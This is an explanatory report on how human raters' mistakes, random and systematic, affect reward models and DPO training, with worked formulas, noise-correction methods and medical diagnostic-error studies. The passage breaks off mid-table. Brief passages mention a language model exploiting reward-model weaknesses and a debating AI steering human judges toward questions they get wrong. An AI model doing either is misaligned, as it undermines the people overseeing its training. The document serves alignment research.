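# Structured and random rater error in human feedback for AI

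## How human comparisons train AI, and what counts as a rater's error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots, using people's judgements of their answers. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the one that seems better. Developers collect thousands of these picks and adjust the system to produce more answers like the ones chosen. Raters are often paid contractors, and they sometimes pick the worse answer.

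The standard methods assume that raters' mistakes are random. Random mistakes fall in all directions, so they largely cancel out over enough comparisons. But raters also make some mistakes repeatedly, in the same direction, on certain kinds of question. More data does not cancel these out, and a system trained on them can learn them. Medicine is a good place to look for such mistakes because researchers can often check a student's or junior doctor's diagnosis against a biopsy or the later course of the illness.

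### From one comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, presents an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

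That choice becomes one line in a dataset, which records the request, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such comparisons to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Raters then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used those rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty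 for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and e^−1.5 is about 0.22, so the probability that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Equal scores would give 50%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, because the difference is the same. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one answer is than another but not how good either is.

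Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. At the scores above, each recorded choice of Ramaphosa pushes the two scores further apart with a strength of 0.18, and each choice of Zuma pushes them together with a strength of 0.82. The strength is one minus the predicted probability of that choice. If 82 raters in 100 choose Ramaphosa, the pushes balance and the scores don't change. If 60 in 100 choose Zuma, a reward model flexible enough to fit the data will end up giving the wrong answer the higher score. This is a majority-wrong pair, one on which raters choose the worse answer more than half the time.

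When a rater ranks nine answers, the ranking produces 36 pairwise comparisons. Each answer appears in eight of them, so misjudging one answer can put up to eight wrong comparisons into the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking were so closely correlated that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them together as separate items. They trained on each ranking as a unit instead.

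The reward model also has to score answers that no rater saw. Liu and colleagues warn that the language model may then exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Some developers no longer collect new human judgements for this stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, instead takes its rewards from an existing open reward model. This saves money, but any mistake that model learned from its training data can pass to every system trained with it.

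### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as the reinforcement learning stage, a high average score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. That problem has a known solution. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives:

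r(answer) = β × log(ideal model's probability of the answer / reference model's probability of it) + a term that depends only on the request

The last term is a sum over every possible answer, so estimating it takes a lot of computation. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and both answers respond to the same request, so the term is the same for both and cancels. The remaining terms contain only probabilities that language models can compute. Developers can therefore put the probabilities of the model they are training into the formula and fit them directly to the raters' choices.

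For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer twice as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected answer half as likely. The log ratios differ by log 4, about 1.39. Multiplying by 0.1 gives an implied score difference of 0.14, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses the preferred answer is about 53%.

DPO removes a stage of training but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it is still exposed to raters' mistakes. Each update gives a comparison more weight the more strongly the model's implied scores contradict the rater's recorded choice. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. But if the model already ranks a pair correctly and the rater got it wrong, the mistaken choice gets a large weight.

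### Error, taste and having no opinion

A rater makes an error when their judgement differs from a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer. For the South African question, the standard is the public record, and a rater who preferred "Jacob Zuma" because they thought it was accurate would have made an error. Raters also choose differently for several other reasons, and the dataset records their choices in the same way whatever the reason.

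Raters may disagree because they have different values. One reader may find GPT-4's advice to check a recent source prudent, while another finds it unnecessary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, and how people may welcome caution on a safety-critical question but dislike it in casual conversation. There is no reference standard for deciding which user is right.

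A rater may also have no opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They classified 25 of these as cases where the rater had no real opinion. For example, one rater scored a greeting and a polite reply at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. It is hard to call any of those scores wrong, since nothing in the exchange favors one over another. In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and could reasonably have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

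Inconsistency is closer to error, but it is not the same thing. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. At least one of those ratings must be wrong, but the inconsistency alone does not show which. A rater who gave 0 to both requests would be consistent and wrong both times. Researchers also differ on what counts as error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for instance, uses "annotation error" for logically inconsistent labels, which its method filters out, and treats differences of degree between raters as real ambiguity for the reward model to represent. Such a filter will not find mistakes that raters make consistently.

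Inconsistent raters can still differ systematically from consistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores may be arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also not known whether the reversed verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

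The rate at which raters agree does not show how often they make mistakes. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Raters would agree about that often if each matched a reference standard 84% of the time and their mistakes were independent. They would also agree about that often if they never made a mistake but split evenly on questions of taste, and such questions made up 55% of the comparisons.

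### Where the word "error" applies

Whether a rater can be wrong depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters apply the judgement of the system's designers to cases the designers have no time for. The reference standard is what the designers would have chosen, and they may overrule a rater whenever they disagree. Coyne classes InstructGPT as an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring raters they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

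When raters' judgments are treated as evidence, they help establish something that does not depend on what the designers think. This may be a fact, such as whether an answer is true or a piece of medical advice is dangerous. Raters can then be wrong in the ordinary sense, and it makes sense to choose them for their expertise. The judgments may instead be evidence of the range of opinion in a community. A rater with an unusual view is then not mistaken, because the aim is to measure how views vary, though an unrepresentative pool of raters can still give a wrong picture of that range.

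When raters are treated as an authority, they decide like a small legislature, and their choices count because of whom they represent. No outside standard determines whether those choices are correct. A rater can still err by pressing the wrong button or misreading the question, but not by preferring one acceptable answer to another.

People running real projects mix these roles, often without noticing. InstructGPT raters had instructions to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or the rater's own convictions. He recommends splitting the task into dimensions and using the role that suits each one. In the South African example, raters could judge accuracy in one question and tone in another. A claim that a rater misjudged accuracy can be checked against a reference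 standard, whereas a claim about tone could only be checked against somebody's preferences.

### Random and structured error

Two imaginary junior doctors reading chest X-rays illustrate the difference between random and structured error. The first makes random errors, because this doctor knows the material but occasionally clicks the wrong box, marking a clear film as abnormal or an abnormal one as clear. Nothing about the film predicts the mistake, and the doctor would probably get it right on a second reading. The second makes structured errors, because this doctor has not learned that a nipple can cast a small round shadow that looks like a lung nodule. The doctor reports a nodule on film after film where the shadow appears, so the errors are always false positives, and the doctor makes them again on a second reading.

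The flip rate of a comparison between two answers is the probability that the recorded preference is the opposite of the correct one. In the simplest noise model, symmetric noise, every comparison has the same flip rate, regardless of content or rater. The standard corrections for noisy labels build on assumptions of this kind. Error is structured when its probability or direction depends in a repeatable way on the content, the rater or the conditions of judgement. Chance can still play a part in structured error, as when a doctor mistakes the same shadow for a nodule seven times in ten.

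The difference affects how well voting corrects errors. Suppose five doctors read each film independently and the majority decides. If each makes a random slip on 10% of films, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1%. If each mistakes the shadow for a nodule 70% of the time, the majority is wrong on about 84% of the films that show it. Adding more doctors with the same gap in their knowledge raises that error rate.

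### Systematic human error as an open problem

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, names "systematic human error" as an open problem in its alignment research agenda. *Cognitive Science*, the part of the agenda on human supervision, lists causes including limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. UK AISI assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in principle know, even if nobody can see it immediately, and that the AI system knows more about the task than its raters do. The first assumption excludes pure differences of taste, and without it a moral blind spot would be hard to tell from a moral disagreement. *AI alignment is a human problem*, another UK AISI publication, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, likewise lists biased judgement separately from contested values and from limited expertise. The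 second assumption fits future systems better than current ones, since many raters today still know more than the system about some of what they judge.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, makes the assumption about raters more precise for debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Asking enough times removes the judge's random errors, but systematic errors require the procedure to ask different questions. The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Even this may not be enough, because the questions people get wrong could be rare among those they normally meet but common among those a debating AI steers them towards.

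A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure that fraction when many of the important questions have no known answer. The reply was that more people, expertise and time can sometimes produce a better answer, and comparing ordinary judges' answers with it shows how often they are wrong.

Medicine routinely checks diagnoses against a separate standard. A pathologist can examine tissue from a suspicious mole, the later course of a patient's illness can confirm or refute a diagnosis, and where neither is possible, a panel of specialists can review the case. Researchers can also give the same cases to medical students, residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) and specialists to see which mistakes fade with training and which persist. These standards have faults. Pathologists disagree about borderline samples, a panel can share a mistaken belief, and a study limited to patients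 who had a biopsy misses people nobody suspected were ill. Still, a confirmed diagnosis lets researchers count errors and see whether they tend in a particular direction, which is rarely possible when a rater has only preferred one chatbot's answer to another's.

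## Random error: what the standard noise models assume

The Bradley-Terry model assigns some probability to a rater picking the lower-scored answer, even with no allowance for mistakes. To account for mistakes, researchers add a second source of randomness, assuming either that raters sometimes answer at random or that a fixed share of recorded choices is reversed.

### Where the randomness comes from

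Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, worked out what must be true of raters for the Bradley-Terry model to hold. In their account, each answer has a true score, which each rater perceives with some personal bias added. The rater then picks whichever answer seems better. Choices look random only because raters have different biases. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between a rater's biases towards the two answers is drawn independently for each comparison from the same logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centered on zero.

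Although they are called biases, these are random error, because on any given pair they favor the worse answer as often as the better one. The formula no longer holds when a rater's bias has a consistent direction, such as overrating every long answer.

In the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose the worse of two answers less often as the gap between the answers' scores grows. They choose it about 38% of the time when the scores differ by 0.5, and about 5% of the time when they differ by 3. The share of correct choices therefore depends on the answers as well as on the raters. Sun and colleagues calculated that if a language model's answers to a request have normally distributed scores with a variance of 1, raters choose the better of two answers about 67.5% of the time. If the variance is 10, the same raters choose correctly about 84.3% of the time.

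A constant chance of a random answer does not fade in this way. Christiano and colleagues introduced it to this field in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where people watched pairs of short video clips of an AI agent's behavior and chose the better one. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model but assumed a 10% chance that the person responded uniformly at random. The predicted probability is then 0.9p + 0.05, where p is the Bradley-Terry probability, so it can never exceed 95%. Without this term, a slip on an obvious pair would be nearly impossible under the model, and training would change the scores a lot to fit it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the 2017 paper does not explain the choice of 10%, and fits the chance to the data instead.

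Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply the same idea to individual raters. In their model, a rater who treats a comparison carefully follows the preference probability, and one who doesn't tosses a coin. The paper lists exhaustion and lack of expertise among the causes of poor ratings. A coin toss is a reasonable description of an exhausted rater, but a worse one of a rater who lacks expertise and so gives the same wrong answer repeatedly.

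The other standard addition is a constant flip rate. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that tests learning methods on simulated raters, generates a choice with Bradley-Terry randomness and then reverses it with a fixed probability. Because the two steps are separate, researchers can increase one kind of noise without the other. A constant flip rate is mathematically equivalent to a constant chance of a random answer. A random answer matches the rater's careful choice half the time, so a 10% chance of a random answer has the same effect as a 5% flip rate.

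In all these models, a flip reverses the choice the rater would otherwise have made, which under Bradley-Terry may already have been the lower-scored answer. A flip is an error if the question has a definite answer that every careful rater would pick, but if careful raters would split 80 to 20, some flips turn a minority choice into a majority one.

### What symmetric noise does to the data

Symmetric noise rests on three assumptions:

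- Every comparison has the same flip rate, whether it concerns a capital city or a drug dose.
- Nothing in the two answers affects whether a flip happens or which way it goes. Raters reverse a choice of the longer answer as often as a choice of the shorter one.
- Raters slip independently. If one rater makes a mistake on a pair, the next rater is no more likely to make it.

The first assumption can fail on its own without doing harm. If flip rates vary for reasons unrelated to the content of the answers, only their average affects the reward model, and that average acts like a constant rate. The variation causes problems when it is correlated with something the reward model can detect.

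The assumption that raters make errors independently matters most when developers collect several ratings of each pair and use the majority choice, because voting does little to correct mistakes that most raters share.

Suppose symmetric noise flips a rater's choice with probability e, and let p be the probability that the rater would choose answer A without any flips. The dataset records A if the rater favored A and no flip occurred, or if the rater favored B and a flip occurred.

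P(recorded choice is A) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Suppose a rater prefers A to B with probability p = 0.8, and each label is flipped with probability e = 0.1. The dataset will record A as the choice with probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Under Bradley-Terry, the score difference is the log-odds of the choice, log(p / (1 − p)), so the flips reduce it from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

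The order of the two answers survives. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives:

P(recorded choice is A) − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so an answer that most careful raters would prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons. When e equals one half, the data contain no information about which answer is better, and when e is above one half, the answer that most careful raters would prefer loses most of the comparisons.

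The size of the gaps does not survive, and large gaps lose the most. With a 10% flip rate:

| Chance of choosing A without flips | True score difference | Recorded rate for A | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 86% | 1.82 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89% | 2.11 |

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the fitted score difference between A and B cannot exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, however much better A is. The flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so the noisy data no longer fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose A's true score is 1.39 above B's and B's is 1.39 above C's, so A's is 2.77 above C's. After the flips, the gaps implied by the recorded win rates are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.76, but the two smaller gaps add up to 2.09. No set of scores can match all three, so the fitted scores are a compromise.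 The ranking is still correct if every answer is compared with every other equally often, because Bradley-Terry then ranks answers by their average win rate, and symmetric noise transforms all those averages in the same way.

Under this formula, the recorded rate for a single pair does not determine either the flip rate or the share of careful raters who would choose A. A recorded rate of 74% could come from a 10% flip rate if 80% of careful raters would choose A, a 20% flip rate if 90% would, or a 26% flip rate if all of them would. Many pairs together put a ceiling on the flip rate, because no recorded rate can exceed 1 − e in the long run. If raters agree 97% of the time on some pairs, a constant flip rate cannot be higher than 3%.

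### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Two common corrections for symmetric noise modify the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In ordinary DPO, the loss L for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice. Both corrections also use the loss that the comparison would have if the choice were reversed.

Label smoothing treats each recorded choice as probably right. In DPO it goes by the name conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. Its loss is a weighted average:

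cDPO loss = (1 − e) × L(recorded choice) + e × L(reversed choice)

With e at 0.1, cDPO trains the model to give each recorded choice a probability of 90% instead of 100%, which stops the model from widening a score difference indefinitely because of one label. But it does not undo the effect of the flips. If A wins a share q of the recorded comparisons, the probability that minimizes the cDPO loss is (1 − 2e)q + e, which is the noise formula applied a second time. In the example, flips had already reduced 80% to 74%, and cDPO reduces it further to 69%. The score difference falls to 0.81, compared with a true value of 1.39.

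Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that removes the effect of the flips on average. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it, then rescales:

rDPO loss = [(1 − e) × L(recorded choice) − e × L(reversed choice)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, suppose the rater's real choice was A. The dataset records A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e. Averaging the loss over the two cases gives L(A) a coefficient of [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e) = 1 and L(B) a coefficient of [−e(1 − e) + e(1 − e)] / (1 − 2e) = 0. The expected loss is therefore L(A), the same as with clean data.

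The same algebra gives the probability that rDPO fits to a recorded rate q:

fitted probability = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With a 10% flip rate, rDPO turns a recorded rate of 74% into 0.64/0.8 = 80%, the rate before the flips. In general, the fitted probability is ½ + (q − ½)/(1 − 2e), where q is the recorded rate and e is the flip rate. rDPO therefore multiplies every pair's distance from one half by the same factor, here 1.25, whatever the reason for the recorded rate. If 60% of raters choose the wrong answer because they share a misconception, rDPO fits 62.5%. It also fits 62.5% if tastes really split 60 to 40, which exaggerates the split.

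The formula gives impossible values when q is above 1 − e or below e. This matters in practice because most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the recorded rate is either 0 or 1. With e at 0.1, a rate of 1 becomes 112.5%. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately could make the rDPO loss ever more negative by widening the gap without limit. The method therefore relies on the model sharing its weights across pairs and on limits to training. Chowdhury and colleagues assume bounded weights in their proofs.

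The corrections also differ in how they treat a label that looks wrong. Suppose the model gives a recorded choice only a 2% chance. Ordinary DPO pushes towards that choice with a strength of 0.98. With a flip rate of 0.1, cDPO reduces the push to 0.88 and rDPO increases it to about 1.1. If the label was flipped, rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does, but it also gains more from the correct labels, which are in the majority. A third option is to train directly on the noise formula, as Christiano and colleagues did with their 10% random answers. The push then falls to about 0.14, because a flip is the most likely explanation for such an unlikely label.

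Noise also raises the amount of data needed, even with the right correction. For a simplified class of language models, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. This is about 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The proof assumes that the developer knows the flip rate e, but in practice developers have to estimate it. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

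Both corrections are easy to apply. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source training library, describes both as options in its DPO trainer. Users set a flip rate between 0 and 0.5. The default is 0, so training doesn't correct for flips unless users change it.

### Tests with injected flips

Researchers usually test these methods by taking preferences they treat as correct, reversing some at random, and measuring how much worse the trained model gets. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for chatbot dialogue, using a large reward model as the reference standard. They measured the win rate, which is how often a trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from.

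At noise rates below 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but became harmful at 50%, where the labels carry no information according to the noise formula.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: random flips, Bradley-Terry randomness with reduced sensitivity to scores, and normally distributed errors added to each answer's score. All three did about the same damage at the same overall rate, and they concluded that the rate of noise matters but the type does not. That conclusion covers only the types they tested, none of which favors any feature of the answers. *B-Pref* had included a rater with such a bias, a "myopic" one who gives more weight to the end of a clip, but Gao and colleagues left it out as unrealistic for text.

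Discarding pairs on which the reference reward model had low confidence did not help with random flips, which are equally common among easy and hard pairs. It did help with the other two kinds of error, which concentrate on close calls, even when it removed more than half the data. A developer would find this improvement harder to reproduce, because the filter used the same reward model that defined the correct answers.

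Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on a simpler task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct preferences for 10,000 training pairs, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. Training on clean labels scored 0.99. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model first, the scores were 0.78 with no correction, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO-style loss. Label smoothing therefore lowered the score in the first setup, as cDPO, and raised it in the second.

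The rDPO experiments also used real human preferences, from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. The true flip rate was unknown, and assuming a rate of 10% worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter model, and another AI system judging the answers, DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 46%, cDPO by 39% and rDPO by 51%. The result suggests that rDPO can help with real data, but it does not show whether the raters' mistakes were random, since nobody had checked which labels were wrong.

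The most recent of these methods, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), estimates a separate reliability weight w, between 0 and 1, for each comparison. It models the chance of the recorded label as w times the chance that the label matches the true preference, plus 1 − w times the chance that it doesn't. A weight of 1 means full trust in the label, one half makes the comparison uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. Giving every comparison the weight 1 − e produces the same model as a constant flip rate of e. RW-DPO first trains an ordinary DPO model, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. A penalty keeps each weight at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label.

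Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates against a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so a score of 50 means the two models did equally well. PLC-DPO is another method that corrects comparisons individually.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
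|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO performed no worse as the flip rate rose, but it is not clear that this was because they found the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11% to 13% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs and did just as well. Both also beat ordinary DPO when there were no injected flips, with win rates of 52.8 and 53.8. Some of the benefit may come from handling mistakes already in the dataset, or from reducing overfitting.

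None of these language-model experiments can show that a method is robust to structured error. The researchers flipped labels without regard to content, so nothing about an answer predicted whether its label was wrong, and a model had no misleading pattern to learn. Raters who consistently prefer confident answers would create such a pattern.

### The case for a single flip rate

The simple model has several advantages. It has one parameter, which developers can tune on held-out data without knowing anything about individual raters. It describes misclicks and lapses of attention fairly well. It often doesn't need to be accurate, because for many purposes a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, shrinking all the gaps between scores doesn't change which answer is kept.

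Sun and colleagues show that the correct ranking of answers can survive rater error under a weaker condition than symmetric noise. Raters must be right at least half the time on every pair, and more often as the gap in quality between the answers grows. Bradley-Terry randomness meets this condition, even with an added constant flip rate below one half.

The conditions for their formal guarantee are harder to meet. In one case, the reward model must agree with 99.5% of raters' choices, and raters must be right about 97% of the time on at least 95% of pairs. The theorem then guarantees the correct order on at least 65% of pairs. Real preference data fall far short of those conditions. If raters agree with one another only as often as the InstructGPT raters did, no reward model can match a new rater's choice on more than about 84% of comparisons. The practical case for the simple model therefore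 depends on the condition that most raters are right on each pair. If most raters are wrong on a pair, no value of e below one half can correct the result.

### When the flip rate depends on content

Even if most raters are right on every pair, a flip rate that varies with content can distort a reward model. The mildest distortion is uneven learning. If raters flip 5% of comparisons about everyday topics and 40% of those about medicine, a true reward gap of 1.39 shrinks to 1.21 on everyday topics and 0.24 on medicine. The model still ranks the answers correctly in both, but training will improve the medical answers much less.

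The reward model can also rank answers in the wrong order, because it cannot learn each pair separately. Sun and colleagues point out that in typical preference data each answer appears in only one comparison. The model has to score each answer using features that other answers share, so a pattern of mistakes in one group of pairs changes the scores of answers outside that group.

Suppose a reward model scores each answer by adding points for accuracy and points for length, although only accuracy matters. Every training pair has one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and without flips 80% of raters would choose the accurate one. In half of the pairs the accurate answer is also longer, and raters flip 5% of their choices. In the other half it is shorter, and they flip 35%. The recorded choices favor the accurate answer 77% of the time in the first half and 59% in the second, so the majority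 chooses correctly in both.

In the first group, the score difference is accuracy plus length, which must equal log(0.77/0.23), or 1.21. In the second, it is accuracy minus length, which must equal log(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. Solving the two equations gives 0.79 points for accuracy and 0.42 for length, but the correct values are 1.39 and 0. If the better answer in a new pair is shorter and has only half the usual advantage in accuracy, it gains 0.39 points for accuracy and loses 0.42 for length, so the reward model gives the worse answer a slightly higher score.

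Applying rDPO with the average flip rate of 20% makes this worse. It turns the recorded 77% and 59% into 95% and 65%, which gives 1.78 points for accuracy and 1.16 for length. Length now counts for 65% as much as accuracy, up from 54%, and on the new pair the worse answer leads by 0.27 instead of 0.03. The correction uses the right average flip rate but applies it to both groups, so it overcorrects the reliable group and undercorrects the other. A better method has to let the flip rate vary by item, or by direction when raters err mostly one way.

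Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where they knew the true preferences. They flipped labels either at random or according to a feature unrelated to quality, then measured how far the direction of the fitted preferences was from the true one. A perfect fit scores 0, and training on correct labels scored about 0.15. With random flips, DPO and rDPO both scored 0.38. With feature-dependent flips, both scored 0.59, so knowing the flip rate did not improve the direction. RW-DPO scored 0.57, only slightly better.

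RW-DPO has trouble with label flips tied to a feature, such as answer length, because it decides which labels to distrust by comparing them with an initial DPO model. Its mathematical guarantees require that model to point in roughly the right direction, and Luo and colleagues note that such flips can prevent this even when they are a minority. If the initial model has learned to favor long answers, the labels that contradict it will include correct choices of short ones.

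## What less experienced clinicians get wrong, and how often

Luo and colleagues designed the flip rate in those simulations to depend on content. Clinical studies can show whether people's real mistakes also depend on content, but their percentages are easy to misread. Some researchers divide wrong diagnoses by all the cases clinicians saw. Others start with a collection of errors and calculate the share with each cause. Those collections usually contain only errors that came to light through an autopsy, a lawsuit or a doctor's own memory, so they are likely to leave out harmless errors that nobody noticed.

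### How researchers classify diagnostic errors

Many later studies borrow their categories of error from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). The researchers collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, doctors who specialize in adult medicine, from autopsies, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. In 90 of the cases the patient was injured, and 33 patients died. The categories are no-fault, system-related and cognitive. *Framing diagnostic error* explains that no-fault errors have causes outside the control of clinicians and hospitals, such as a disease that appears in an unusual way. System-related errors come from the organization around the clinician, for example from faulty equipment or poor communication between teams. Cognitive errors are failures in the clinician's own knowledge, data gathering or reasoning.

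Most of the 100 errors had several causes. Seven were purely no-fault. Among the other 93, system problems contributed to 65 and cognitive problems to 74, so 46 involved both. The most common single cause was premature closure, settling on a diagnosis without considering reasonable alternatives any further. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. These figures cover only errors that came to light, most of them harmful. We can't tell from them how often premature closure leads to a wrong diagnosis without a count of the patients whom the same doctors diagnosed correctly.

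Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, asked physicians to describe up to three diagnostic errors they had made or seen, and sorted 583 of these errors by the stage at which the diagnosis went wrong. About 44% arose in testing, which covers ordering, performing and reading tests and following up the results. Another 32% arose when the clinician weighed the possible diagnoses, 10% in taking the patient's history, 10% in the physical examination and 3% in referral to a specialist. These percentages are shares of the errors that physicians remembered and chose to report. Respondents had made 30% of the errors themselves and had seen someone else make nearly all the rest.

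The kind of failure depended on the disease. When physicians missed a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) or a drug reaction, the main failure in 46% of cases was not considering the diagnosis in time. With cancers, the leading failures were not ordering a needed test (15%) and misreading a test (14%). Classifying these errors takes judgement. When two of the researchers independently classified 60 of the cases by stage, their agreement had a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

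Radiologists use a simpler division, between findings the reader did not see and findings the reader saw but misinterpreted. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* puts the first group at 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors and the second at 20% to 40%. A misinterpretation can err in either direction, but a reader who overlooks an abnormality always errs towards calling the image normal, so at least 60% of the errors in this count are in that direction. However, misses may be easier to discover, because an overlooked tumor keeps growing, so the figure does not show whether radiologists report too few abnormalities overall.

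### Medical students: 304 wrong diagnoses in 704 attempts

Unlike the studies above, which started with errors, *Diagnostic errors by medical students* (Braun, Zwaan and colleagues, 2017) started with cases and could therefore count correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones. The 88 participants were fourth- and fifth-year students from two medical schools in Munich. Each student worked through eight computer cases in which the patient was short of breath. Students could open the history, the physical examination and ten technical tests in any order, as often as they liked. They then named a diagnosis and explained in writing how they had reached it, but were not told whether they were right.

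The researchers set the correct diagnosis for each case beforehand, and the software logged every screen that a student opened. One researcher assigned each wrong diagnosis a single main cause, using a modified version of the categories from Graber and colleagues. A second researcher coded 11% of the explanations and agreed closely with the first (kappa = 0.86).

The students were wrong in 304 of 704 attempts (43%). The table gives each cause as a share of the errors and of all attempts.

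| Main cause | Errors | Share of 304 errors | Share of 704 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate skills, such as misreading an X-ray | 75 | 24.7% | 10.7% |
| Inadequate knowledge of the condition | 49 | 16.1% | 7.0% |
| Faulty context generation: unaware of relevant aspects of the case | 47 | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Faulty triggering: an inappropriate conclusion from the findings | 35 | 11.5% | 5.0% |
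| Misidentification: mistaking one disease for another | 30 | 9.9% | 4.3% |
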